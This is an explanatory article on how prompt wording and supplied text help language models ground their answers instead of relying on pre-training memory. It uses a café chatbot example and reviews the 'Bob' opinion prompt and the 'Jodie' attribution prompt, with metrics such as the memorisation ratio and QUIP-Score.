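# Grounding language models in the prompt to reduce hallucinations from pre-training knowledge

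## What it means to ground an answer in the prompt

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Grounding that answer in the prompt means basing it on the text the model receives before it answers, and adding nothing that the text doesn't support. For example, a hospital, bank or shop that uses a model to answer questions about its own patients, prices or opening hours usually writes those facts into the prompt. Grounding is harder than it sounds because the model also learned a lot of information in training, some of which is wrong, out of date or about a different business.

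### Two sources for one answer

During training, a developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The weights come to store much of what the text contained. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or "memory" for short. It isn't stored as a list of entries that someone could open and correct.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so conversations with customers don't alter them. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing, and whatever happened later is missing from the model's memory. A developer can train the model further on new material, but Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023) call this inefficient and often impractical in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*. Some facts, such as a company's internal vocabulary or a customer's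 file, were never in the training text. Web search doesn't change the weights either. The model receives the results through its input, like everything else it learns after the cutoff.

Suppose that in 2024 the website of a café called the Linden and a few directories listed its closing time as six o'clock, and a model was trained on those pages. In 2026 the owner sets up a chatbot using that model and writes in the system prompt that the Linden closes at eight. The system prompt is the set of instructions a developer places before the conversation, which the customer usually doesn't see. When a customer asks what time the café closes, the model's weights favour "six", while the prompt favours "eight". The model uses both to compute its answer, and the answer doesn't show which one the time came from.

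Take the prompt away and only memory is left. Models then guess a lot, even under instructions not to. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of this from 6,000 hard questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models get no documents and no search tool, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's answers, then sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. What the test calls the hallucination rate is

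incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted),

or how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that runs the test, put that rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, it had reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). These figures aren't comparable with scores from 2025 because they use the firm's revised question set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

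Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% rate applies only to the 42% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it was wrong on roughly 5% of the whole test. All the models were invited to decline to answer, and some declined far more often than others. The test doesn't measure grounding, since the models had no text to stay within, but it does show what a model may fall back on when a customer asks the Linden's chatbot about something the owner forgot to write down.

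### Four situations

Four relations between the prompt and the model's memory matter for grounding. The café still closes at six in the first row below, and its closing time has moved to eight in the others.

| Situation | Closing time in the prompt | Closing time in memory | True closing time | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt agrees with memory | Six | Six | Six | Six |
| Prompt contradicts memory | Eight | Six | Eight | Eight |
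| Prompt lacks the fact | None | Six | Eight | "I don't have the closing time" |
| Prompt is false | Nine (a typing error) | Six | Eight | Nine, with a warning if the prompt contains a clue to the error |

When the prompt agrees with what a model learned in pre-training, a correct answer is almost no evidence that the model used the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would still answer "six". *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) criticizes existing tests of geographic knowledge because they score whether an answer is correct, and so cannot distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened to be right.

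That is why so many experiments deliberately create a contradiction, called a context-memory conflict. A model's context-follow rate is the share of such questions on which it gives the supplied text's answer. For the Linden, the model should follow the prompt, because the owner knows the hours and the old directory is out of date. But that is a choice about whom to trust, which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes explicit and calls a "conflict policy". In one of its worked examples, the policy ranks retrieved documents above memory. The documents say that a fictional country, Freedonia, has no capital, so a model that names one is hallucinating. The verdict could differ under another policy. For example, a fact-checking tool that receives a stranger's essay should not treat the essay as the authority.

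If the prompt lacks the fact, the model should abstain by saying that the supplied text doesn't contain it. The drawback is that the model's memory might be right, and a chatbot that keeps telling people to phone instead isn't very useful. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) lists the balance between answering from the context, answering from memory and not answering as an open problem. For opening hours, the case for abstaining is fairly strong, since the customer can't tell a current fact from an outdated one and may arrive to find the business closed.

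A false prompt looks the same to the model as a contradiction, because in both cases the prompt gives one time and the model's memory gives another. The cases differ only in the café's actual hours, which the model cannot check. So an instruction strong enough to make the model answer "eight" in the second row will also make it answer "nine" in the fourth. A clue inside the prompt can help (a second line that still gives eight, say), and then the better answer reports both times and flags the mismatch. Without such a clue, whoever maintains the prompt has to correct it. Experiments are needed to show how models handle planted errors.

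### Two meanings of hallucination

Whether "nine" is a hallucination depends on which of two meanings is intended. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucination, where the output conflicts with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, where it conflicts with the instructions, the supplied material or the model's own earlier text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction and illustrates the second kind with a summary that says the US regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the regulator approved it in 2019. It also notes that the field uses several overlapping sets of terms, so two papers on hallucination may be counting different things.

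Grounding uses the faithfulness sense of hallucination, in which a hallucination is any statement that the supplied text does not support, whether or not it is true. By that definition, "nine" is fine, while "eight" would be a hallucination because it comes from somewhere other than the prompt. Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly accept the counterintuitive consequence that even a well-supported claim is ungrounded if it disagrees with the chosen knowledge base.

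A grounded answer can also be out of date, even if its source has no typing errors. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) includes a reply from a system that searched a stored copy of Wikipedia. Asked about the footballer Thierry Henry, the system called him the current manager of Monaco. He had the job when the researchers saved their copy but had since left.

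Scores that check only against sources miss this kind of error. *DREAM* (2026) describes a controlled demonstration with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a correct claim and a plausible false one, each with a source supporting it. As the experimenters replaced more of the correct claims with false ones, an existing score that compares claims with their citations didn't change, even when every claim was false, while a score that checked outside knowledge fell steadily. The sample is small, but the result hardly needs a larger one, since the first score doesn't check whether the sources are correct. If the Linden's owner audits the chatbot against the prompt, every answer that repeats the owner's own mistake will pass.

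### A strict definition

Many earlier tests called an answer grounded if it contained the expected phrase. Lee and colleagues considered that too lenient. On their definition, a model truly grounds its answer when it

1. uses all the necessary knowledge in the supplied text, and
2. brings in no other knowledge, such as facts from its weights.

In one example, a personnel department gives a model a candidate's CV and asks about the candidate's qualifications. One reply leaves out an important item and undersells the candidate, while another adds something from the model's memory and oversells them. Both replies are relevant to the question and overlap heavily with the CV, so a lenient test would accept them.

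To turn the definition into a number, Lee and colleagues break text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. ("Napoleon is a French general" makes two.) Annotators mark which facts in the supplied text are essential to the question. Precision is then the share of facts in the answer that the supplied text contains, and recall is the share of essential facts that appear in the answer. The final score, called F1, combines them:

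F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the Linden's prompt gives a closing time of eight o'clock for Monday to Saturday and five o'clock for Sunday, and both facts are essential. A chatbot that gives only the weekday time has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½, for an F1 of about 0.67. One that gives both times but adds a sunny terrace, which isn't in the prompt, has a precision of ⅔ and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.8. The omission therefore lowers the score more than the invention does. A customer who arrives at seven on a Sunday might also consider the omission worse, but a hospital could well consider the invention worse.

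Lee and colleagues tested 25 models from 2023 or earlier on 480 questions about Wikipedia documents. GPT-3.5 drafted the questions and answers, the researchers selected the best questions, and annotators replaced the drafted answers. In a second version, annotators changed well-known facts in the documents to contradict what a model had probably learned in pre-training. This lowered the grounding score by an average of 4.7 points out of 100, while adding related but unnecessary documents to the original version lowered it by 10.7. Even with only the necessary, unaltered documents in the prompt, the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, scored 65.7. Models generally did worse on recall than on precision, so much of the shortfall came from leaving things out. They also grounded their answers better on obscure topics than on popular ones.

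Comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 2, each with 13 billion weights, best justifies the strict definition. The basic version included the right answer 81.6% of the time and the chat-tuned version 84.8%, but their grounding scores were 26.1 and 55.9, respectively. The basic version tended to give long replies that mixed the supplied facts with others from memory, and a test that checks only for the right phrase barely detects this.

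There are several objections to this strict standard. Someone has to decide which facts are essential, and a customer who asks on a Tuesday may not need Sunday's hours. The standard also bans additions that are harmless or helpful. Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly warn that models tuned hard for grounding may become less helpful and start quoting their sources word for word. Finally, an automatic scorer checks whether each fact is present, and it can make mistakes, although its correlation with human judges (84.1) was close to the human judges' correlation with each other (88.6).

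### Supplying the facts and telling the model to rely on them

"The Linden closes at eight" supplies a fact, while "Answer only from the information above, and if the answer isn't there, tell the customer so" is an instruction about how to use it. The two are easy to confuse because developers often write them side by side.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts relevant text in the prompt but does not make the model prefer that text to its memory. It helps when there are too many documents to place in every prompt, as in a hospital that may have thousands. A RAG system cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the system searches the index and adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model answers. Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly write that it is "not a given" that the model will stay within the passages, especially where they conflict with what it learned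 in training.

Supplying text reduces hallucination, and researchers had good evidence of this in conversation before ChatGPT existed. Shuster and colleagues trained BART-Large, a model with about 400 million weights (tiny by current standards), for open-ended chat with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Researchers from the lab then read 100 replies per model and marked whether any part was factually incorrect, so "hallucination" here means false about the world. Without retrieval, 68.2% of replies contained an error. With it, the figure ranged from 7.9% to 21.5%, depending on the design. Adding more text made the best system less accurate, raising its error rate from 7.9% with five passages to 19.8% with twenty-five. The judges also found the best system slightly less engaging, rating 78% of its replies as engaging, compared with 85.5% for the model without retrieval.

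The large drop in errors comes from the supplied text and the training combined. Shuster and colleagues trained their models to reply with the passages as input, but did not instruct them to trust the passages. Later work has also used training. Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly describe developers who tune models on examples of well-grounded answers, including some where the text is deliberately chosen to contradict the model's pre-training knowledge, and others who use a second model to check each answer for unsupported claims.

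The Linden's owner can't retrain a model that belongs to OpenAI or Google, but can add an instruction to the prompt in a minute. The instruction may not work, however. In an early result, Lee and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their models' grounding scores and the same models' scores on a separate test of obeying simple rules.

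## Early prompts that attribute the text to a speaker

Two groups of researchers found that adding a few words to a prompt could change which source a language model uses. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to make models follow the text in the prompt. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) had nearly the opposite aim and asked models to repeat what they had memorised from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Both groups changed only the prompt, so the Linden's owner could have used either method.

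### Asking what Bob thinks

Zhou and colleagues begin with a short passage that names Elon Musk as the CEO of Twitter. They gave it to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 with 175 billion weights, and asked who the CEO of Twitter was. The model answered Jack Dorsey, who still had the job in its training data. They then compared several ways of putting such a question:

| Wording | Template |
|---|---|
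| Plain | [text] [question]? |
| Attributed | [text] [question] based on the given text? |
| Instructed | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. [text] [question]? |
| Opinion-based | Bob said, "[text]" [question] in Bob's opinion? |

Each template also has a "Q" before the question and an "A" where the answer should start. To get the instruction, a program had GPT-3.5 propose several and kept the one that worked best on sample questions. A fifth wording combined the instruction with the attribution to Bob.

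For the Linden, the opinion-based prompt would be: Bob said, "The Linden closes at eight." What time does the Linden close in Bob's opinion? An old directory in the model's training data is as relevant as the prompt to the plain question of when the Linden closes, but only the prompt contains what Bob said. Zhou and colleagues took the idea from how people answer questions. Someone who knows a fact can state it without reading the page, but must read it to learn what its narrator thinks.

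That is a reason to expect the wording to work. The experiments measured only whether it did, so they don't show that the model treats the question as one about Bob.

### The memorisation ratio

To create conflicts, Zhou and colleagues used Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. They replaced the answer in each passage with a random name of the same type. In a passage about the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, for example, "Bosco" replaced Lady Gaga. They kept only the questions that the model could answer correctly without any passage, which left 2,773 for text-davinci-003. If the model still answered "Lady Gaga" when given the altered passage, the name had probably come from memory.

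The memorisation ratio is

M = p_o ÷ (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of replies containing the original answer and p_s is the share containing the substituted one. Suppose a model gives the original answer to 30 questions out of 100, the substituted answer to 60 and something else to 10. Its memorisation ratio is 30 ÷ (30 + 60), or about 33%, and its context-follow rate is 60%. A model that always follows the text has a ratio of 0.

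The ratio excludes replies that contain neither answer. A model that gave 3 original answers, 6 substituted ones and 91 irrelevant ones would also get 33%, so it helps to look at the shares of original and substituted answers as well. The ratio also relies on the lenient phrase-matching that Lee and colleagues criticised.

These are the ratios for text-davinci-003, in per cent. For the last two columns, the prompt also included up to 16 worked examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer.

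| Wording | No examples | Factual examples | Counterfactual examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.2 | 53.3 | 7.0 |
| Attributed | 16.6 | 41.0 | 4.9 |
| Instructed | 17.7 | 40.8 | 6.8 |
| Opinion-based | 11.0 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Opinion-based and instructed | 9.1 | 29.3 | 3.0 |

The paper's main result is a fall in the ratio from 35.2% to 3.0%, achieved by combining the opinion wording, the instruction and the counterfactual examples. The opinion wording alone, which attributes the text to Bob, lowered the ratio to 11.0% and raised the context-follow rate from 59.0% to 79.4%. Adding "based on the given text" instead, with no imaginary speaker, lowered the ratio by about three quarters as much.

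Counterfactual examples had a larger effect than any wording. In these examples, the passage gives a false answer in place of the true one, and the sample answer repeats the false one. A model can continue that pattern only by reading the passage. In a factual example, the passage agrees with the model's memory, so answering from memory also fits the pattern. Zhou and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the factual examples helped so little. With the plain wording, they made results worse, raising the ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%.

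There is some reason to discount the low figures in the last column, because the examples and the test questions came from the same editing procedure and the model may partly have learned what an edited passage looks like. The procedure also leaves traces of the original text. The Bosco passage still mentions "her most recent studio album Joanne", which is Lady Gaga's, so a careful reader might well suspect an error. The Linden's owner would also have to write false examples for a live chatbot, and these are strange to show a model that talks to customers.

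The opinion wording helped much less on a second task, where the model had to choose the relation between two people or things mentioned in a sentence. It lowered the ratio from 22.5% to 20.5%, while "based on the given text" raised it to 24.6%. Combining the opinion wording with the instruction and counterfactual examples lowered the ratio to 11.6%. On Natural Questions, the opinion wording alone also cut the ratio for a much smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, from 44.6% to 16.4%.

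Prompting a model to rely on what Bob says could also make its answers worse when Bob is right. Zhou and colleagues tested this with the original, unaltered passages. Without examples in the prompt, the share of replies containing the correct answer fell slightly, from 92.1% with the plain wording to 91.3% with the opinion wording. The opinion wording doesn't help when the prompt contains an error. If the Linden's owner types "nine" as the closing time by mistake, the wording attributes that mistake to Bob.

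### Larger models and missing answers

The same experiments covered three smaller OpenAI models, the smallest with about 0.3 billion weights. On the questions each model could answer from memory, larger models generally had lower memorisation ratios, meaning they more often dropped the memorised answer when the passage contradicted it. But the largest model could answer 2,773 questions from memory and the smallest only 121, so larger models returned memorised answers more often across the full set of questions.

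To test abstention, Zhou and colleagues used 113 multiple-choice questions about the news, each with documents from a web search. For 50 of the questions, the documents didn't contain the answer, so the right choice was "I don't know". One of these questions asked from which African country the runner Mo Farah had been trafficked to the UK, but the only text provided was a short biography of a gas campaigner. text-davinci-003 chose Somalia with the plain wording and "I don't know" with the opinion wording.

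Combining the opinion wording with the instruction raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions by 57.2 percentage points without examples and by 16.3 points with three examples. Accuracy on the answerable questions stayed perfect. The gain is large, but the test was small and made abstaining easy by listing "I don't know" among the choices. A customer who asks the Linden's chatbot about parking doesn't supply such a list. The smaller models did not improve consistently. Zhou and colleagues suspect that these models had poor reading comprehension and low confidence in many answers, so the opinion wording pushed them towards "I don't know" even when the documents contained the answer.

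### Quoting Wikipedia from memory

Weller and colleagues added a phrase such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to the question, without supplying a document, hoping that the model would draw on the well-edited part of its training data. They call an answer grounded if it quotes that data exactly. This is the wrong target for a business that wants its own facts to override the model's memory, because the prompt is meant to bring out that memory.

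Their measure, QUIP-Score, is a character n-gram precision. An n-gram here is a run of n consecutive characters, counting spaces and punctuation, and Weller and colleagues set n to 25, or about five words. The score is

QUIP = n-grams in the answer that also occur in the corpus ÷ all n-grams in the answer.

The corpus in the main experiments was a 2020 copy of Wikipedia. As a small example, suppose the corpus is a single old web page that reads "The Linden is a café that closes at six o'clock." A chatbot replies, "The Linden is a café that closes at eight o'clock." The reply has 50 characters, so it contains 26 overlapping 25-character runs, starting at characters 1 through 26. The first 36 characters, up to and including the space before "eight", match the page, and 12 runs lie entirely within them. The other 14 runs include part of "eight" and have no match. The score is 12 ÷ 26, or about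 0.46.

If the chatbot had copied the old page word for word, it would have scored 1 and given customers a closing time two hours too early. The same copied text would score 1 even if the customer had asked about parking, because the formula doesn't include the question. The score also doesn't detect paraphrase, so a correct answer in different words can score close to 0. Weller and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound for this reason.

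An answer can contain more text from Wikipedia and still be wrong, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A trivia question asks what, according to Smokey Bear, "only you can" do, and the answer is to prevent forest fires. When GPT-J-Instruct, a small open model, received the Wikipedia instruction, it replied "Only you can remember" and explained what memory is. That explanation contained more text from Wikipedia than the one it gave without the instruction.

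The wording changed how much the models quoted. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT gave a short answer and an explanation, the quoting score for the explanation averaged 32.8% with no added phrase and 37.0% with "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." Asking for information from Reddit lowered it to 26.5%, so the effect depended on the source named, not only on the extra words. The effect on correctness was much smaller. The share of exactly correct short answers rose from 32.9% to 33.9% on Natural Questions and fell from 77.8% to 76.6% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

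Weller and colleagues also checked 50 answers from each of four score bands for hallucinations, meaning claims that are false about the world. They found them in 20% of answers scoring below 0.25, 22% of those between 0.25 and 0.5, 12% of those between 0.5 and 0.75, and 6% (three answers) of those above 0.75. Quoting may have prevented some errors, but the subject probably matters too. The same researchers found that ChatGPT quoted more on popular topics, which it was presumably also more likely to get right. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that models stayed closer to supplied documents when the topic was obscure. Both findings make sense if models remember more about popular topics, which would help them quote from memory but interfere with following the prompt.

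Later researchers pursued both aims through training. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes how to train models to quote from their pre-training data, using QUIP-Score to measure the quoting. *Context-DPO* (2024) builds on the idea behind counterfactual examples. It describes how to train a model on pairs of replies to an altered passage, so that the model prefers the reply that follows the passage over the one that gives the real-world fact.

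### The same wording on later models

The models in both 2023 papers are obsolete. Zhou and colleagues published their final version in December 2023, and OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 and the three smaller models on January 4, 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. OpenAI has since retired the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. A prompt that corrected a weakness in those models could be useless or harmful in their successors, so researchers had to test the wording again.

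In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) tested whether an opinion-based prompt would make GPT-4o abstain when the supplied material lacked the answer. They wrote 331 questions and answers from Singapore government material on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. They removed each question's answer from the material supplied with it, so GPT-4o should always have abstained. With the opinion-based prompt, it abstained on 32% to 39% of questions, depending on how they selected the remaining material. With a plain instruction to rely only on the supplied text and to say when the information was missing, it abstained on 49% to 61%. When GPT-4o answered anyway, at most a third of its answers were even partly correct under either prompt.

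The two wordings ranked in the opposite order from what Zhou and colleagues found, possibly because the tests were designed differently. Their models could pick "I don't know" from a list, while GPT-4o had to decide to write it. The plain instruction explicitly requested that answer, while a question about a narrator's opinion doesn't and may even lead the model to guess what the narrator would have thought.

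The narrator's identity can also matter. In one experiment from *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), the prompt gives an object's colour as purple, contradicting the model's memory that it is green, and the answer varies with whether the prompt attributes the claim to a high- or low-authority source. Bob has no authority, but a chatbot's prompt could name the café's owner instead. Newer models may not need a speaker to follow a simple contradiction. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that five recent models mostly followed a single contradicting sentence with no speaker attached, though they did so much less often when asked to use their own knowledge.

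## The hospital and finance test of the "Jodie" prompt

Addlesee (2024), in *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions*, combined a quoted speaker with the phrase "according to" in one prompt. The prompt attributed a short text to an invented person called Jodie W. Jenkins and told models to answer according to Jodie. The questions were about a hospital and about finance. This raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points, and by 28 in the best case, compared with supplying the same text without a speaker. The test was small, and its design can't show that Jodie works better than a plain instruction to use only the text.

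### A robot in a memory clinic

The wording comes from SPRING, an EU research project that built robots to talk with several people at once in busy public places. Its humanoid robot, ARI, is 1.65 metres tall and has cameras, microphones and a touchscreen on its torso. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee et al., 2024) describes trials between May 2023 and January 2024 at Broca, a day-care hospital in Paris that assesses older people for suspected dementia. Patients usually come with a friend or relative and spend much of the day waiting for results or for the next appointment. More than 60 patients and companions took part. The trials measured how acceptable and usable they found the robot, not how accurate its answers were.

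In *Multi-party Multimodal Conversations Between Patients, Their Companions, and a Social Robot*, Addlesee, Cherakara and colleagues (2024) explain how the robot produced those answers. They ruled out models such as ChatGPT, which run on an outside company's computers, because patients might reveal personal details. Instead they used Vicuna-13b-v1.5, an open model with 13 billion weights, which was the best one their own hardware could run. They put the hospital's information in its prompt, along with a few rules, such as that it wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

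On a set of questions about the hospital, wrong or missing answers fell from 29.2% with the project's older, hand-designed system to 11.5% with the language model. The two systems differed in much more than prompt wording, so this comparison provides little evidence about the Jodie prompt's effect.

The model's memory could still introduce errors. In one example, a visitor tells the robot "We are hungry". The robot gives directions to the café and adds that they should fast before their visit, although the prompt contained no such rule. The advice sounds plausible because some medical tests require fasting, and a patient who believed it would go hungry for no reason. The same researchers mention a patient who needs to know how long to wait for medication to wear off before driving. In that case, a figure from the model's memory could do much more harm.

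Addlesee introduces the problem with two examples of a model's memory interfering with the prompt, one about aspirin and one about Twitter, which changed its name to X in July 2023. Models have read a great deal about both, so what they remember can override a hospital's own rule about a drug or a recent change at a famous company. Even the better answer in the Twitter example includes the words "its CEO", which don't appear in the accompanying text. Under Lee and colleagues' strict definition, that answer isn't fully grounded because it brings in outside knowledge.

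### A hospital that doesn't exist

The healthcare passage describes a fictitious hospital because a model that read the real hospital's website in training could answer questions about that hospital correctly from memory. The finance passage also contains information that no model could have seen in training. Each passage is about 600 words long and comes with 50 questions.

About 70% of the questions ask for something the passage states, and the other 30% require some reasoning. If the passage were about the Linden, the model could answer "What time do you close on Sunday?" by looking up the closing time. "I finish work at half past five on Sunday, so can I still get a coffee?" would require reasoning, because the model has to compare that time with the five o'clock closing time.

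Because the hospital is invented, a correct answer is much better evidence that the model used the passage, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret. With Zhou and colleagues' altered passages, an answer such as "Lady Gaga" pointed to memory, but a model can't have memorised the visiting hours of an invented hospital. A wrong answer about the hospital may come from general knowledge of how hospitals work, as with the advice to fast, or from misreading the passage or a mistake in reasoning.

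An accuracy score counts all of these as errors. Some of the improvement with Jodie may therefore come from better reading in cases where the passage did not conflict with the model's memory. The paper's subtitle describes reducing hallucinations "caused by static pre-training knowledge", which is a more specific claim than its accuracy figures can support.

### Four prompts

Addlesee compared four ways of presenting the passage. In the hospital test they were:

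| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Basic | [passage] [question] |
| Jodie | Jodie W. Jenkins said "[passage]". Answer according to Jodie W. Jenkins. [question] |
| Expert | Jodie W. Jenkins said "[passage]". Answer according to UnitedHealth. [question] |
| Wikipedia | Jodie W. Jenkins said "[passage]". Answer according to Wikipedia. [question] |

For the Linden, the second prompt would read: *Jodie W. Jenkins said "The Linden closes at eight." Answer according to Jodie W. Jenkins. What time does the Linden close?* It resembles the prompt that quotes Bob but doesn't ask for anyone's opinion. A Google search suggested that no celebrity has Jodie's name, so a model shouldn't have learned anything about such a person in training.

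The Expert prompt names UnitedHealth, an American health insurer. Addlesee included this prompt and the Wikipedia prompt to check that any benefit didn't come merely from adding "according to".

### Forty more correct answers

Addlesee and colleagues report the hospital results for seven models. One of them, Llama-70b-chat, appears twice, the second time with a temperature of 0.95. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The Llama models belong to Meta's Llama 2 series. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of the 50 questions that each model answered correctly, and the last gives how many more questions it answered correctly with Jodie than with Basic.

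| Model | Basic | Jodie | Expert | Wikipedia | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-12b | 36 | 42 | 32 | 34 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 98 | 92 | 90 | 2 |
| Llama-7b-chat | 56 | 84 | 72 | 74 | 14 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 60 | 60 | 50 | 58 | 0 |
| Llama-70b-chat | 64 | 82 | 70 | 68 | 9 |
| Llama-70b-chat, temperature 0.95 | 68 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 6 |
| Vicuna-13b-v1.1 | 46 | 54 | 12 | 26 | 4 |
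| Vicuna-13b-v1.5 | 70 | 74 | 52 | 56 | 2 |
| Mean | 61.8 | 71.8 | 56.3 | 59.3 | 5 |

Jodie's mean accuracy gain over Basic was 10 points in the hospital test, or 40 more correct answers out of 400, and 14 points in the finance test, or about seven more correct answers per model. Jodie did better than Basic in all eight finance comparisons and in seven of the eight hospital comparisons. The two prompts tied in the other hospital comparison, which used Llama-13b-chat.

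Llama-7b-chat accounts for 14 of the 40 extra correct answers in the hospital test, and without it the mean gain would be 7.4 points. Each question is worth 2 points, so GPT-4 rose from 94% to 98% by answering 49 questions correctly instead of 47. If the Jodie prompt had no real effect and each changed answer was as likely to get worse as better, a difference of two or more questions in either direction would occur at least half the time.

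Llama-7b-chat's gain, from 28 correct answers to 42, is much harder to dismiss as chance. Even in the least favourable case, where the "Jodie" prompt corrected 22 answers and spoiled eight, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time.

Vicuna-13b-v1.5, the model inside the hospital robot, answered only two more questions correctly with the Jodie prompt and still got 13 of the 50 wrong. A developer who had tested only that model would have had little reason to adopt the wording, although it is easy to add.

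The 15 rises look more impressive than any one model's result. Chance would produce 15 changes in the same direction about once in 16,000 tries if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't. All eight runs in each domain used the same passage and the same 50 questions, so a few questions that happen to suit Jodie's wording could raise several scores together. The models are also related, since four of the eight runs used Llama 2 models and two used versions of Vicuna. The results are good evidence that the wording helped this group of models on these 100 questions, but weaker evidence that it would help a different model with the Linden's opening hours.

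### Naming a source that isn't there

The Jodie prompt also beat the Expert and Wikipedia prompts for every model in the hospital test. These prompts differ only in the name after "according to", yet replacing Jodie with UnitedHealth lowered the mean from 71.8% to 56.3%, which is worse than Basic. Adding "according to" is therefore not enough, because the result also depends on the name.

The comparison leaves the reason for this result unclear. The Expert prompt quotes Jodie and then asks for an answer according to UnitedHealth, which it doesn't quote. A model that took this request literally could reply that it has no statement from UnitedHealth, or it could draw one from its pre-training knowledge. Either response would probably be marked wrong. The Wikipedia prompt has the same problem. There is independent evidence that such requests can mislead a model, since Weller and colleagues found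 that pointing models towards other sources made them worse at tasks that depend on Wikipedia's content.

The two prompts probably lower accuracy, so they are poor substitutes for a neutral instruction. Vicuna-13b-v1.1 answered 46% of the questions correctly with the Basic prompt but only 12% when the prompt mentioned UnitedHealth. Jodie's advantage over these prompts shows that the named source should match the quoted one, but not that a prompt needs to name a speaker at all.

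Llama-7b-chat, which gained the most from Jodie, also improved with the mismatched names. Its accuracy was 56% with Basic, 72% with UnitedHealth, 74% with Wikipedia and 84% with Jodie, so more than half of its 28-point gain didn't require the right name. Basic places a question after a passage, without an instruction. The other three prompts put the passage in quotation marks and tell the model to answer, and either change might have helped.

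It would be fairer to compare the Jodie prompt with "Answer only from this passage", or even "Answer according to the passage", but Addlesee tested neither. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, adding "based on the given text" had about three quarters of the effect of attributing the text to a speaker, so a plain instruction might account for much of Jodie's effect too.

Attribution itself may have an effect. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. When they attributed one table to a source and marked the other "No source available", all 13 models shifted towards the table with a source, even if that source was a private individual with an invented name. When both tables had a source, the models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and both to individuals and social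 media users.

That experiment sets one supplied text against another, while the Jodie prompt is meant to override the model's memory, so the result may not carry over. Still, credibility is an unlikely explanation for Jodie's lead over the Expert prompt. A large health insurer should look more authoritative than an unknown person, yet UnitedHealth did worse in all eight runs. The mismatch explains this better, and it suggests an obvious prompt that Addlesee didn't try, which is to attribute the passage to the hospital and ask for an answer according to the hospital.

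### Copying the passage and answering the question

Addlesee also calculated QUIP-Scores, Weller and colleagues' measure of exact quotation, comparing the answers with the supplied passage instead of Wikipedia. A high score means much of the answer copies the passage. These are the hospital scores for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100, next to their accuracy.

| Model | QUIP, Basic | QUIP, Jodie | Accuracy, Basic | Accuracy, Jodie |
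|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b-v1.1 | 64.93 | 80.95 | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 41.04 | 42.92 | 94% | 98% |
| Dolly-12b | 38.71 | 35.74 | 36% | 42% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 48.51 | 41.18 | 60% | 60% |

Vicuna-13b-v1.1 copied far more of the passage than GPT-4 did but got nearly half the questions wrong. Dolly-12b copied less with Jodie than with Basic but answered more questions correctly. The QUIP-Score fell with Jodie in two of the eight hospital runs, although the paper's abstract describes the prompt as improving grounding "consistently".

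These mismatches arise because the score does not depend on the question, so copying an irrelevant sentence from the passage earns a perfect 100. A correct one-word answer, such as "five" for the Linden's Sunday closing time, is too short to contain any of the 25-character runs that the score counts.

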